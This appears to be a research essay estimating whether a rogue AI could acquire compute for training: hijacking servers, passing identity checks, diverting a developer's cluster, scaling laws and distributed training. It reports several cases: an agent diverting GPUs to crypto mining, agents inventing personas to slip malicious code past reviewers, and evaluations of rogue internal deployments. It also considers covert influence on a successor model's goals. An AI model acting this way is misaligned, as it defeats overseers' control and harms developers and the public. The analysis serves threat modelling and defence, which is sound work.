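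Smaller purchases can be detected too. The Vanguard USA also mentions an October report that linked 32 restricted B300 chips, enough to fill four eight-chip servers, to the state-owned operator China Telecom. The link was discovered because somebody had left a monitoring tool exposed to the internet.

### How much computing power hijackers have taken

In most recorded cases of hijacked computing power, the thieves used it to mine cryptocurrency, which turns computing power directly into money. They often earned little for the number of machines they controlled. In 2018 the security company Proofpoint described Smominru, a botnet of more than 526,000 Windows computers that had mined cryptocurrency worth between $2.8 million and $3.6 million. In January 2024 Ukrainian police arrested a man who had allegedly used hacked cloud accounts to create over a million virtual servers, which mined about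 $2 million. A virtual server can be a small part of a physical one, so a million of them may run on far fewer than a million physical machines.

Two fraud cases give a better idea of how much computing a thief can get, because prosecutors put a price on it. In 2021, Charles Parks obtained $3.5 million of services from two cloud companies without paying and used them to mine less than $1 million of cryptocurrency. Matthew Ho used other people's identities to run up more than $5 million in unpaid bills in 2017 and 2018, and was briefly one of the biggest users of Amazon's cloud by data volume, according to US prosecutors. At the October 2026 price, $5 million would rent 2,500 H100s for a month, but it is only about 0.6% of the $900 million bill for a frontier-sized block.

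Parks got less than 30 cents of cryptocurrency for each dollar of computing. A rogue AI could get the full value of the computing power it hijacked by using it to run itself, since it wouldn't need to sell anything.

These are only the known cases, so bigger ones may exist. There is some reason to doubt that they are much bigger, because somebody usually receives the bill, and an owner who might overlook an extra $500 is unlikely to overlook an extra $5 million.

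An actor that hijacks machines also keeps losing them. If it captures a steady number each month, its stock settles at

machines held = machines captured per month × average months before the owner takes one back

The stolen METR key lasted three weeks. If hijacked servers lasted as long, an actor would have to capture about 145 eight-chip servers a month to hold 100 (800 chips). To hold 100,000 chips, it would have to capture some 18,000 servers a month while victims grew more alert. If owners noticed in half the time, the same capture rate would sustain a fleet half as large. Defenders can therefore limit the size of a hijacked fleet without stopping every break-in, as they can with household devices.

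### Whether an AI can pass as a customer

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether AI models could do the separate tasks that replication requires, including getting money and computing power. AISI ran seven frontier models through the 20 evaluations in *RepliBench*, mostly using simulated versions of outside services. The models were good at navigating cloud companies' websites, choosing a server of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. In 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

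All seven models failed the identity check completely. The test required a photograph of a face and a matching identity document good enough to fool a simple system, and the models' documents were often crude drawings. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to using ordinary financial services without human help. It also expected this result to become outdated quickly, because better image generators had come out after the test.

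On 11 of the 20 evaluations, average success rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025, according to AISI's later report. An average can rise a long way while one hard task stays unsolved, so this increase doesn't show whether models now pass identity checks. The simulated checks were also simpler than many real ones, which may compare a document with official records or ask for a live video.

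The newest evidence about deceiving people comes from *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026), which reports that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 cybersecurity test runs at AISI. Most of these agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, the agent invented several people to help it get malicious code past human reviewers. AISI had lowered the models' safeguards and given them internet access, and it found no evidence of real harm. Inventing an online persona is much easier than passing a bank's document check, but an agent that can manipulate strangers might persuade one to open an account for it with their own passport, which would pass the check.

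The agents that Air and colleagues tested broke into servers instead of renting them, so they faced no identity checks. Such checks at cloud companies mainly push a rogue AI towards hijacking servers or finding human accomplices. Both are slower and riskier than renting with a credit card, so the checks are useful even though neither route requires the AI to pass them.

### Using the developer's own cluster

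A frontier developer has already paid for a large cluster of chips, connected them and arranged the power, and it routinely gives AI agents access to them for research. An agent working there could get computing power without renting or buying it, just by using some of the hardware for a purpose nobody had approved.

Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Researchers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent they were training, had diverted some of their GPUs to mining cryptocurrency without being asked.

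METR uses "rogue deployment" to mean a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In February and March 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months, so this finding may already understate what current models can do.

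Even a tiny share of a large cluster could be a lot of hardware for a small rogue AI. One per cent of 100,000 chips is 1,000 chips, which would cost $2 million a month to rent. Three months' rent would exceed the total value of Ho's fraud. Fast links also connect these chips, and the developer's newest weights may be on the same network.

A rogue AI that shares a company's cluster gets some computing power for free, but it can't easily turn a small share into a large one. Engineers at frontier companies compete for chips, and their own jobs would slow down or stop if half the cluster became unavailable. Training a frontier model in secret would take most of the cluster for months, and the people who had planned to use it would probably notice.

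An agent that already helps to build the developer's next model might not need a secret training run, because it could try to influence that model's goals during the developer's own run. The size of the cluster would then be no obstacle, since the developer would be providing it. Defenders would have to check the work that agents do on approved projects, because watching only for missing chips would not reveal this.

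## How large a frontier training run has to be

A frontier training run takes about 100,000 H100s, which cost about $900 million to rent for the run. A small rogue AI can't get that many. How much this holds it back depends on what a smaller run would produce and on whether the required size is rising or falling.

### The largest runs so far

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Developers rarely publish these figures, and some newer models have probably used more. Two forum discussions give outsiders' estimates. In *My picture of the present in AI*, a calculation for Anthropic's Mythos starts from the power available to a leading AI company in late 2025. It assumes 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their top speed, which gives 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives the same figure for the largest models of 2026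 and projects about 2×10²⁸ by 2028.

The Mythos calculation also assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. A developer that trains at 8 bits therefore needs about half as many chips for the same FLOP. A small actor can also train at 8 bits, so this doesn't change the ratio between them.

In 2017, researchers trained the first transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, on eight GPUs in 12 hours. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 GPUs over two months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Since 2020, the computing power used in frontier runs has grown fivefold a year and their cost 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The largest known data centre now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, 15 times that of a block of 100,000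 H100s.

### Experiments, data and staff

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies, two of which disclosed their research spending when they went public.

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
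| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $500 million |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. If the same shares applied to a $900 million final run, the developer would spend $4 billion to $9 billion on research computing in total.

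Experiments matter because a large run with a poor recipe wastes money. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, makes this point in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* According to the same article, Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals despite its record amount of training data, and some observers blame weaker algorithms.

A follower should be able to skip many of the experiments by learning what worked for the leaders. Denain and Wu looked for this in their data. MiniMax's high share for final runs fits the idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. The data cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so the question is still open. A rogue AI that had worked inside a frontier company might already know much of the recipe.

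Data and staff are also expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. For models of GPT-4's generation, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs and hardware for 47% to 67%, according to IBTimes Singapore's *AI Inference Costs Redefine Enterprise Budgets*. A rogue AI could do the staff's work itself, but it would need hardware to run the copies doing that work.

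### What a hundredth of the computing power buys

Is a hundredth of a training run as useless as half a bridge? Researchers can estimate this with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs of different sizes. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of a text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version of the best-known one, the Chinchilla law:

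L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training run's total FLOP. The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because human text is partly unpredictable. The other term is the avoidable loss.

| Training run (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's run | Avoidable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10²⁶ | All | 0.078 | 1.78 |
| 5×10²⁵ | A tenth | 0.111 | 1.81 |
| 5×10²⁴ | A hundredth | 0.159 | 1.86 |
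| 5×10²² | A ten-thousandth | 0.324 | 2.02 |

Cutting the run to a hundredth of its size doubles the avoidable loss. On average, the larger model is as uncertain about the next token as somebody choosing among 5.9 equally likely options, compared with 6.4 for the smaller model. The model still works at every size in the table. The formula comes from much smaller runs than these and doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so the losses are approximate, but loss falls smoothly as runs grow over a very wide range of sizes.

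Memory sets a strict minimum size for the computer. Under the Chinchilla law, a developer gets the most from a given amount of computing power by using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP then trains a model with about 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, training needs 33 TB of memory, or about 410 H100s. Epoch AI notes that if the model and its training data structures fit in memory, nothing fundamental prevents a developer from training it for longer. The other 99,600 or so chips in a 100,000-chip cluster shorten the run.

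A smaller run therefore gives a weaker model, and whether that model is worth training depends on the alternatives. A run of 5×10²⁴ FLOP is about a seventh of what the 16,000 GPUs used to train Llama 3.1 405B could do in two months. That model's weights have been free to download since 2024. Better methods would make up some of the difference, but a model trained from scratch has to beat the best one the actor could copy for free, and the free models keep improving. For most small actors, this rules out training from scratch, even if their run would be far above any technical minimum.

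### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish performance, such as loss, from capabilities, such as solving coding problems. They say that performance improves continuously while capabilities may emerge abruptly. If a rogue AI needed a capability that appears only above 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 5×10²⁴ FLOP would not provide even part of it, so the larger run would be indivisible for that purpose.

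There is a fairly good reason to doubt that the jumps are real. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, extend an earlier argument that smooth progress looks sudden when a test gives credit only for a perfect answer. If an answer has T tokens, every one has to be right, and errors are independent, then

chance of a correct answer = e^(−avoidable loss × T)

The avoidable losses from the scaling law give these chances:

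| Length of answer | Run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 5×10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 93% | 85% |
| 10 tokens | 46% | 20% |
| 50 tokens | 2% | 0.04% |

On a 1,000-question test with 50-token answers, the larger model would get about 20 right and the smaller one probably none. Nothing sudden has happened inside either model, but a researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that the ability appears somewhere between the two sizes. Real errors aren't independent, and models can often correct themselves, so the numbers are only an illustration.

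The gap may still matter a great deal to whoever uses the model. If failures have no consequences and results are easy to check, the larger model needs about 50 attempts per success and the smaller one about 2,800. The smaller model has a tenth of the parameters, so each attempt uses about a tenth as much computing power, and each success uses nearly six times as much as with the larger model. But if the first failure alerts a defender, the smaller model effectively can't do the task at all.

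Any such threshold also changes over time. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, shrank 50-fold in that period. So even if some ability does require a minimum scale, that minimum would hold only for the methods of a given date.

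### Why a small actor can't just train for longer

Extra chips only save time, so an actor with 1,000 H100s could in principle complete a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Running at 40% of their top speed, the chips would take about 40 years.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out how long a run can usefully be. Consider a developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it starts early, it has more time. If it starts late, it has better chips, better methods and more money. Suppose that these three together improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run of length T has to start T years before the deadline, so what it achieves is proportional to

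T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Splitting g into the growth rates of hardware, software and spending gives

T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

where g_H is the growth rate of computing power per dollar, g_S that of software efficiency and g_I that of the developer's spending. Each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If the factors are 1.37, 3 and 3.5, the rates are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25. They add up to 2.67, so T is 0.375 years, or 4.5 months.

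An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed does about 4.7×10²¹ FLOP in 4.5 months. A run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 106,000 H100s to finish in that time. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach only 4.7×10²⁴ FLOP.

Newer estimates of the growth factors change the result somewhat. Epoch AI now estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a lower estimate of growth in spending.

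| Case | Hardware | Software | Spending | Longest useful run | H100s for 5×10²⁶ FLOP | FLOP from 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older hardware estimate | 1.37 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 months | 106,000 | 4.7×10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI's newer hardware estimate | 1.49 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.4 months | 109,000 | 4.6×10²⁴ |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.0 months | 96,000 | 5.2×10²⁴ |
| Much faster software progress | 1.49 | 10 | 3.5 | 3.0 months | 157,000 | 3.2×10²⁴ |
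| Flat budget | 1.49 | 3 | 1 | 8.0 months | 59,000 | 8.4×10²⁴ |

The cluster also has to be larger if the chips work less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume that Chinese developers get 15% to 35% of top speed from their export-grade chips in the main stage of training. At 25%, the 4.5-month run would need about 170,000 chips.

Spending in the formula means the actor's own budget, so a rogue AI with a steady income belongs in the bottom row of the table. It should train for about eight months, which gets less than twice as much from its 1,000 chips as training for 4.5 months would. A rogue AI whose resources double every month gains so much by waiting that its best run lasts only about five weeks.

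A developer that can add new chips mid-run has less reason to wait for a bigger budget. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026 and got a limit on run length of 10.2 months with their original growth rates. With factors of 1.49, 3 and 3.5, their equation gives about six months. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI leaves out budget growth for the same reason and gets 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. It also finds that the length of frontier runs has been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year and would reach the limit around 2027.

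The limit on run length is gradual. A run twice as long as the best length achieves 74% as much by the deadline. One five times as long achieves 9%, and beyond that the figure soon becomes negligible. So a small actor can extend a run by a few months while losing little, but it can't make up for a hundredfold shortage of chips by training longer.

Sevilla and colleagues note that their model doesn't fit a customer who rents a small share of the available chips. Such a customer does best to wait until just before the deadline and then rent many chips for a short time. A fixed sum buys about the same number of chip-hours whether the customer rents many chips briefly or fewer for longer, so a renter is limited by its budget. A rogue AI with $9 million could rent 1,000 H100s for 4.5 months or 4,500 for one month, and either would give it about a hundredth of the compute of a frontier run.

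### A threshold that moves in two directions

As chips and methods improve, the same model gets cheaper to train. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because more actors can afford a given level of performance. Anyone who keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. Large developers benefit from this too, so they still reach new capabilities first, while older capabilities spread to everyone else.

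A small actor that spends as much each year as 1,000 H100s cost now would need about 106 times more effective computing power to match a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of today's frontier. While it waited, hardware improvements would multiply its computing power by 1.49 a year, and the rest of the increase would have to come from software.

| Yearly gain from software | Time until the small actor can match 5×10²⁶ FLOP |
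|---|---|
| None | 11.7 years |
| 2 times | 4.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.1 years |
| 10 times | 1.7 years |
| 20 times | 1.4 years |

Researchers disagree widely about which row is right. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of two to six times a year. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though its author admits that the evidence is shoddy. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, estimates 16 or 60 times, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts about 20 for the next year. A critic in the article's forum discussion objects that these high figures depend mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so a later model could match them with far less.

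The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lower figures mostly describe how much the best methods improve. The higher ones describe how quickly others reproduce a leader's results, which is easier because they can use the leader's published ideas and train on its model's answers. A small rogue AI would be trying to reproduce existing results, so the higher figures may be more relevant to it, although they are less certain.

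If progress continues for long enough, small clusters that nobody monitors could train dangerous models. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer GPU would be enough and governments could no longer control AI by controlling chips.

The frontier recedes in the meantime. With software gains of three times a year, the small actor would need 3.1 years to match Grok 4's run. By then, at the recent pace, frontier runs would be about 150 times larger. That pace may not last, since Epoch AI estimated that with the methods of 2024, a three-month run beyond 2×10²⁸ FLOP would lose efficiency because the chips would spend too long moving data. (Training on larger batches of text at a time could raise that ceiling a lot.)

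Mertens and colleagues found that the best models' training runs grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, and that computing power explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as small ones, and even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their computing power as those at the 10th. A small actor with poor methods could therefore waste most of its 1,000 chips, and very good methods could help it more than several thousand extra chips would.

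### Whether small runs get the same gains

The calculation above assumes that better software helps small and large runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work had found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain.

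Further experiments compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM, at several model sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolated to the larger runs of 2023, the results imply a total gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to transformers and the better balance between model size and data described by the Chinchilla law together account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. In very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over ten years may have been only about 20 times, less than the gain from better chips.

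This would put small actors at a disadvantage, because much of the apparent progress in software would be available only to those with enough hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the result as conclusive. Epoch AI is rightly more cautious. The experiments stopped below 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying their results to runs of 10²³ FLOP means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. They also left out most improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks may be the larger part of recent progress. An earlier statistical study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), allowed for gains that grow with scale and found that they had contributed little.

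A run on 1,000 H100s reaches nearly 5×10²⁴ FLOP, which is hundreds of times larger than the 2023 runs that Gundlach and colleagues used as their upper reference point. An actor of that size already gets the full benefit of transformers and of balanced training. It would miss only future methods that help above that scale. Such methods may well exist, but these experiments don't show how common they are. An actor with ten chips may also miss some of the existing gains.

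### Do small models catch up in the end?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that a developer with a small, fixed budget can eventually catch up with the leader. They compare a "meek" developer, which spends a constant $1,000 per model, with a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The leader's advantage in loss grows at first, but each further improvement takes more computing power than the last, so the leader's progress slows as it nears the minimum possible loss. The meek developer approaches that minimum later, and the gap closes.

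The same reasoning applies to a rogue AI that starts with a hundredth of the frontier's computing power and has a flat budget. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.49 each year, software improves by a factor of 3, and the leader's spending grows by a factor of 3.5, the Chinchilla law gives the following results.

| Years from now | Small actor's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Difference | Ratio |
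|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 | 0.078 | 0.081 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.041 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 14 |

The difference shrinks steadily, as the meek-models argument predicts, but the ratio grows. Fogelson and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper with Gundlach, show more generally that small models eventually catch up on any measure that has a maximum, such as a test score of 100%, but that the leader may stay ahead for good on a measure that has none. For example, the length of task that a model can finish is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step. If avoidable loss is taken as the error rate, the small actor's model would manage tasks half as long as the leader's now and a fourteenth as long in ten years, even while their scores on any fixed test converged.

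Beating humans at chess is an example of a measure with a maximum. The best engines keep getting stronger, but a cheap smartphone already beats every human player, so a better engine doesn't help someone who only wants to beat humans.

The data so far don't settle which pattern dominates. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that models at a fixed low price per token had been catching up with the best models, but the gap was constant or widening for models with a fixed number of parameters. They also warn that their argument is about learning to predict human text, and that reinforcement learning may work differently because it can teach a model skills that aren't in the text.

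How large a training run a rogue AI needs probably depends on the task. Fogelson and colleagues expect that for some dangerous abilities, such as running a phishing campaign or reproducing a known software vulnerability, most of the harm comes once a model reaches a certain level of capability. A small actor eventually reaches that level, even if the frontier is far ahead by then. Other tasks depend on beating an opponent, such as adapting an attack to defenders who use newer models. A small actor could improve at these tasks every year and still lose more often.

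## Whether training can be split across scattered machines

The estimate that a frontier run needs about 106,000 H100s assumes that they all work as one machine. If scattered machines could do the same job, an actor could collect them a few at a time, and a large connected block of chips would no longer be an indivisible input. Researchers have got much better at training across scattered machines since 2023, but the largest run over ordinary internet links with published figures used only about a thousandth of the computing power used to train Grok 4.

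Distributed training here means training one model at separate sites joined by slow links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses the term only for runs that one organisation coordinates, and calls a run "decentralised" when many owners contribute machines and nobody is in charge. A rogue AI's training run fits neither description well, because the AI would direct the whole run while owning few or none of the machines.

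### What the chips have to exchange

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through its own share of a batch of text. It calculates how every parameter should change, and these proposed changes are called gradients. The groups then average their gradients and make the same change to every copy. No group can start the next batch until this exchange is finished. Each parameter has one gradient, so a model with 671 billion parameters produces 671 billion numbers at every step.

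Chips within a group also have to exchange results many times per step, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Pluralis Research, describes how data centres are built around this traffic. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers exchange tens of gigabytes a second with one another. In NVIDIA's newest systems, each GPU has an 800-gigabit-per-second link to other racks, and the heaviest traffic stays within the rack. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, about 13,000 times slower than that link.

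Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Each site has to send and receive a 32-bit number for every parameter, so one exchange over a 60-megabit link takes

2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 8 days

Training took about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years, or about 300 years with a one-gigabit connection.

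Training can be split between distant sites if the link between them is fast enough. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres about 1,000 km apart, at over 96% of the speed of a single site. Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* These companies use private fibre. One commercial link between two clusters 52 miles apart carries 111.2 terabits a second, according to StorageReview's *WhiteFiber's Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster*. That is as much as 1.9 million home connections can upload. A small rogue AI can't realistically get a link like that unless it is already working inside a company that has one. Otherwise, it has to use the public internet and reduce the traffic between its machines.

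### Exchanging less often

The most important remedy is to let each site train alone for a while. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, every site starts from the same weights θ and takes perhaps 500 steps on its own data. The sites then compare where they have ended up. If there are M sites and site m now has weights θₘ, the average change is

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] ÷ M

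The method treats Δ as one large gradient, uses it to update the shared weights, and sends the new weights to every site for the next round. With 500 local steps per round, the sites exchange data 500 times less often, which cuts the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example to about ten.

This costs some quality. The sites see different text and drift apart between exchanges, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. The cost also rises with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, experiments found that going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computing power, so a run needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty grows like this:

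| Sites of equal size | Computing power needed for the same result | Useful work, in units of one site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.5 times | 5.3 |
| 64 | 2.3 times | 28 |
| 512 | 3.4 times | 152 |
| 4,096 | 5.1 times | 809 |
| 10,000 | About 6 times | About 1,700 |

Only the first two rows of the table come from experiments, and the rest are extrapolated. Adding sites keeps helping, but by less and less. In the table, 1,000 H100s spread evenly over 64 sites would do about as much training as 440 in one place. A run that costs two or three times as much puts an actor at a disadvantage but doesn't stop one who can pay for it.

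Memory still sets a minimum size for each DiLoCo site. Each site trains a whole copy of the model, so a model with 671 billion parameters, at the usual 16 bytes each, needs 10.7 TB of memory at every site, which takes about 135 H100s. An actor with one machine in each of a thousand homes can't use the method for a model of this size, however fast the connections are.

### Sending smaller updates

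Sites can also compress what they send, either by rounding each number from 32 bits to eight or four, or by sending only the largest changes. Both make the update less accurate, so most methods record what was left out and add it to the next update. A small change that keeps pointing in the same direction therefore builds up until it is sent.

Applied to the DeepSeek example, the savings multiply.

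| Method | Time spent on exchanges over a 60-megabit link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5,000 years |
| 500 local steps between exchanges | 10 years |
| The same, with 4-bit numbers | 15 months |
| The same, sending a quarter of the numbers | 4 months |

Four months is not longer than a normal frontier training run. Nobody has shown this exact combination working at this size, and the quality losses may add up. Still, the figure makes it hard to argue that slow links rule out large distributed runs.

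Actual runs have compressed their updates even further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each group of 4,096 therefore took 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times less. The sites exchanged updates only once every 30 local steps, so they sent over 4,000 times less data than ordinary training would have.

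This design is hard to extend to many more sites because every site downloads every other site's update. One update for the 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 GB, so with 20 sites, each downloads nearly 40 GB per round. With 1,000 sites, each would download about 2 TB, unless a central server added the updates together first. *SPICE* (November 2026), a newer method, partly avoids this by having each site exchange small parts of the model with a limited number of neighbours. For the same traffic, sending fewer numbers to more neighbours gave better models. The method limits the loss of quality as sites are added but doesn't remove it.

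### Training while the data is in transit

A site's chips sit idle while it waits for an exchange to finish. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 training run organised by the company Prime Intellect, trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so its chips were busy 82% of the time. Later versions of DiLoCo send the model in pieces while training continues. Each piece arrives a few steps late, which seems to do little harm if the delay is short.

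Google's newest version, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), removes the waiting by letting each group of chips train at its own speed. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, and a group that fails drops out and rejoins later. In an ordinary cluster, by contrast, one fault can stop everything. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

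The researchers simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average, so that something broke every 26 seconds. Training split across eight independent groups of chips spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue with fewer chips after a failure. A model with 5 billion parameters trained with these failures averaged 69.8 on tests of language ability, compared with 70.1 for one trained normally without any. The groups could also use different generations of chip.

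Models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well with eight groups as with one, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.5-fold penalty for eight sites. Google may have found a better way of combining updates, or the tests may be too coarse to show the difference. Google ran the experiments in its own data centres, with about a thousand real chips, so the method's tolerance of failures is better established than its performance on home connections.

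### Splitting the layers

Pipeline training avoids the memory requirement because no site has to hold the whole model. It divides the layers among a chain of machines, as when several machines run one model together, but corrections to the weights also have to pass back along the chain.

The machines then have to send each other the model's intermediate results. The model that Avraham and colleagues trained takes text in pieces of 4,096 tokens and represents each token with 5,120 numbers. At 32 bits per number, each transfer to the next machine is 671 megabits, which takes over three seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second link. Pluralis designed the model so that these results can be made 100 times smaller without any further loss, which cuts the transfer time to about 0.03 seconds.

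Larger models suit this method better. Doubling the number of values per token doubles the traffic but quadruples the calculation, so each machine spends less of its time waiting. This partly offsets the penalty for having many sites. However, the chain can go no faster than its slowest part.

Pluralis tested the method in public between 14 May and 23 June 2026. It trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of text, and let strangers contribute machines with gaming or workstation graphics cards. Machines from 330 contributors took part over the 40 days, though never many more than 60 at once. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of computing power, the run processed text at 63% of the speed of a centralised run.

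The 63% measures only speed, not any harm from the compression. To assess quality, the researchers compared Pluralis-8B with a centralised run that used the same compressed design and stopped less than halfway through. Pluralis-8B came out only slightly worse. The last part of the chain was holding the others up, but the researchers decided against adding machines there because the extra copies would have drifted apart, which would have outweighed the gain in speed.

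### Reinforcement learning scatters more easily

Scattered machines can independently generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning. They only need a recent copy of the model, and they send back text, which is tiny compared with gradients. In asynchronous training, they keep working with weights perhaps two to five steps out of date while new ones arrive.

Prime Intellect used this method in INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines contributed attempts. The machines generating attempts supplied four times as much computing power as those doing the training, so about 80% of the work needed no fast links. The scattered machines still had to download new weights regularly. At 16 bits per parameter, the model is 64 GB, which takes about 12 minutes to download at 700 megabits a second, the median speed among Pluralis's contributors.

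Part of the overhead of scattered training is repeated work, since the trainer has to run every attempt through the newest version of the model again. The effect on the model's quality is less certain. Kryś and colleagues point to tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though nobody has established whether the scattered training or some more general flaw was the cause. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a normal cluster.

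### How large the runs have been

The table shows how many H100-hours three from-scratch training runs would take at 40% of top speed, and what those hours would cost at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour.

| Run | Parameters | Training FLOP | Machines at one time | Equivalent H100-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 servers with eight H100s each | 42,000 | $114,000 |
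| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 servers, mostly with eight B200s each | 330,000 | $900,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 105, including 44 of Pluralis's own | 21,000 | $59,000 |

All three were serious technical achievements, but an ordinary customer could have rented the same amount of computing for less than $1 million in each case, whereas a frontier run costs about $900 million.

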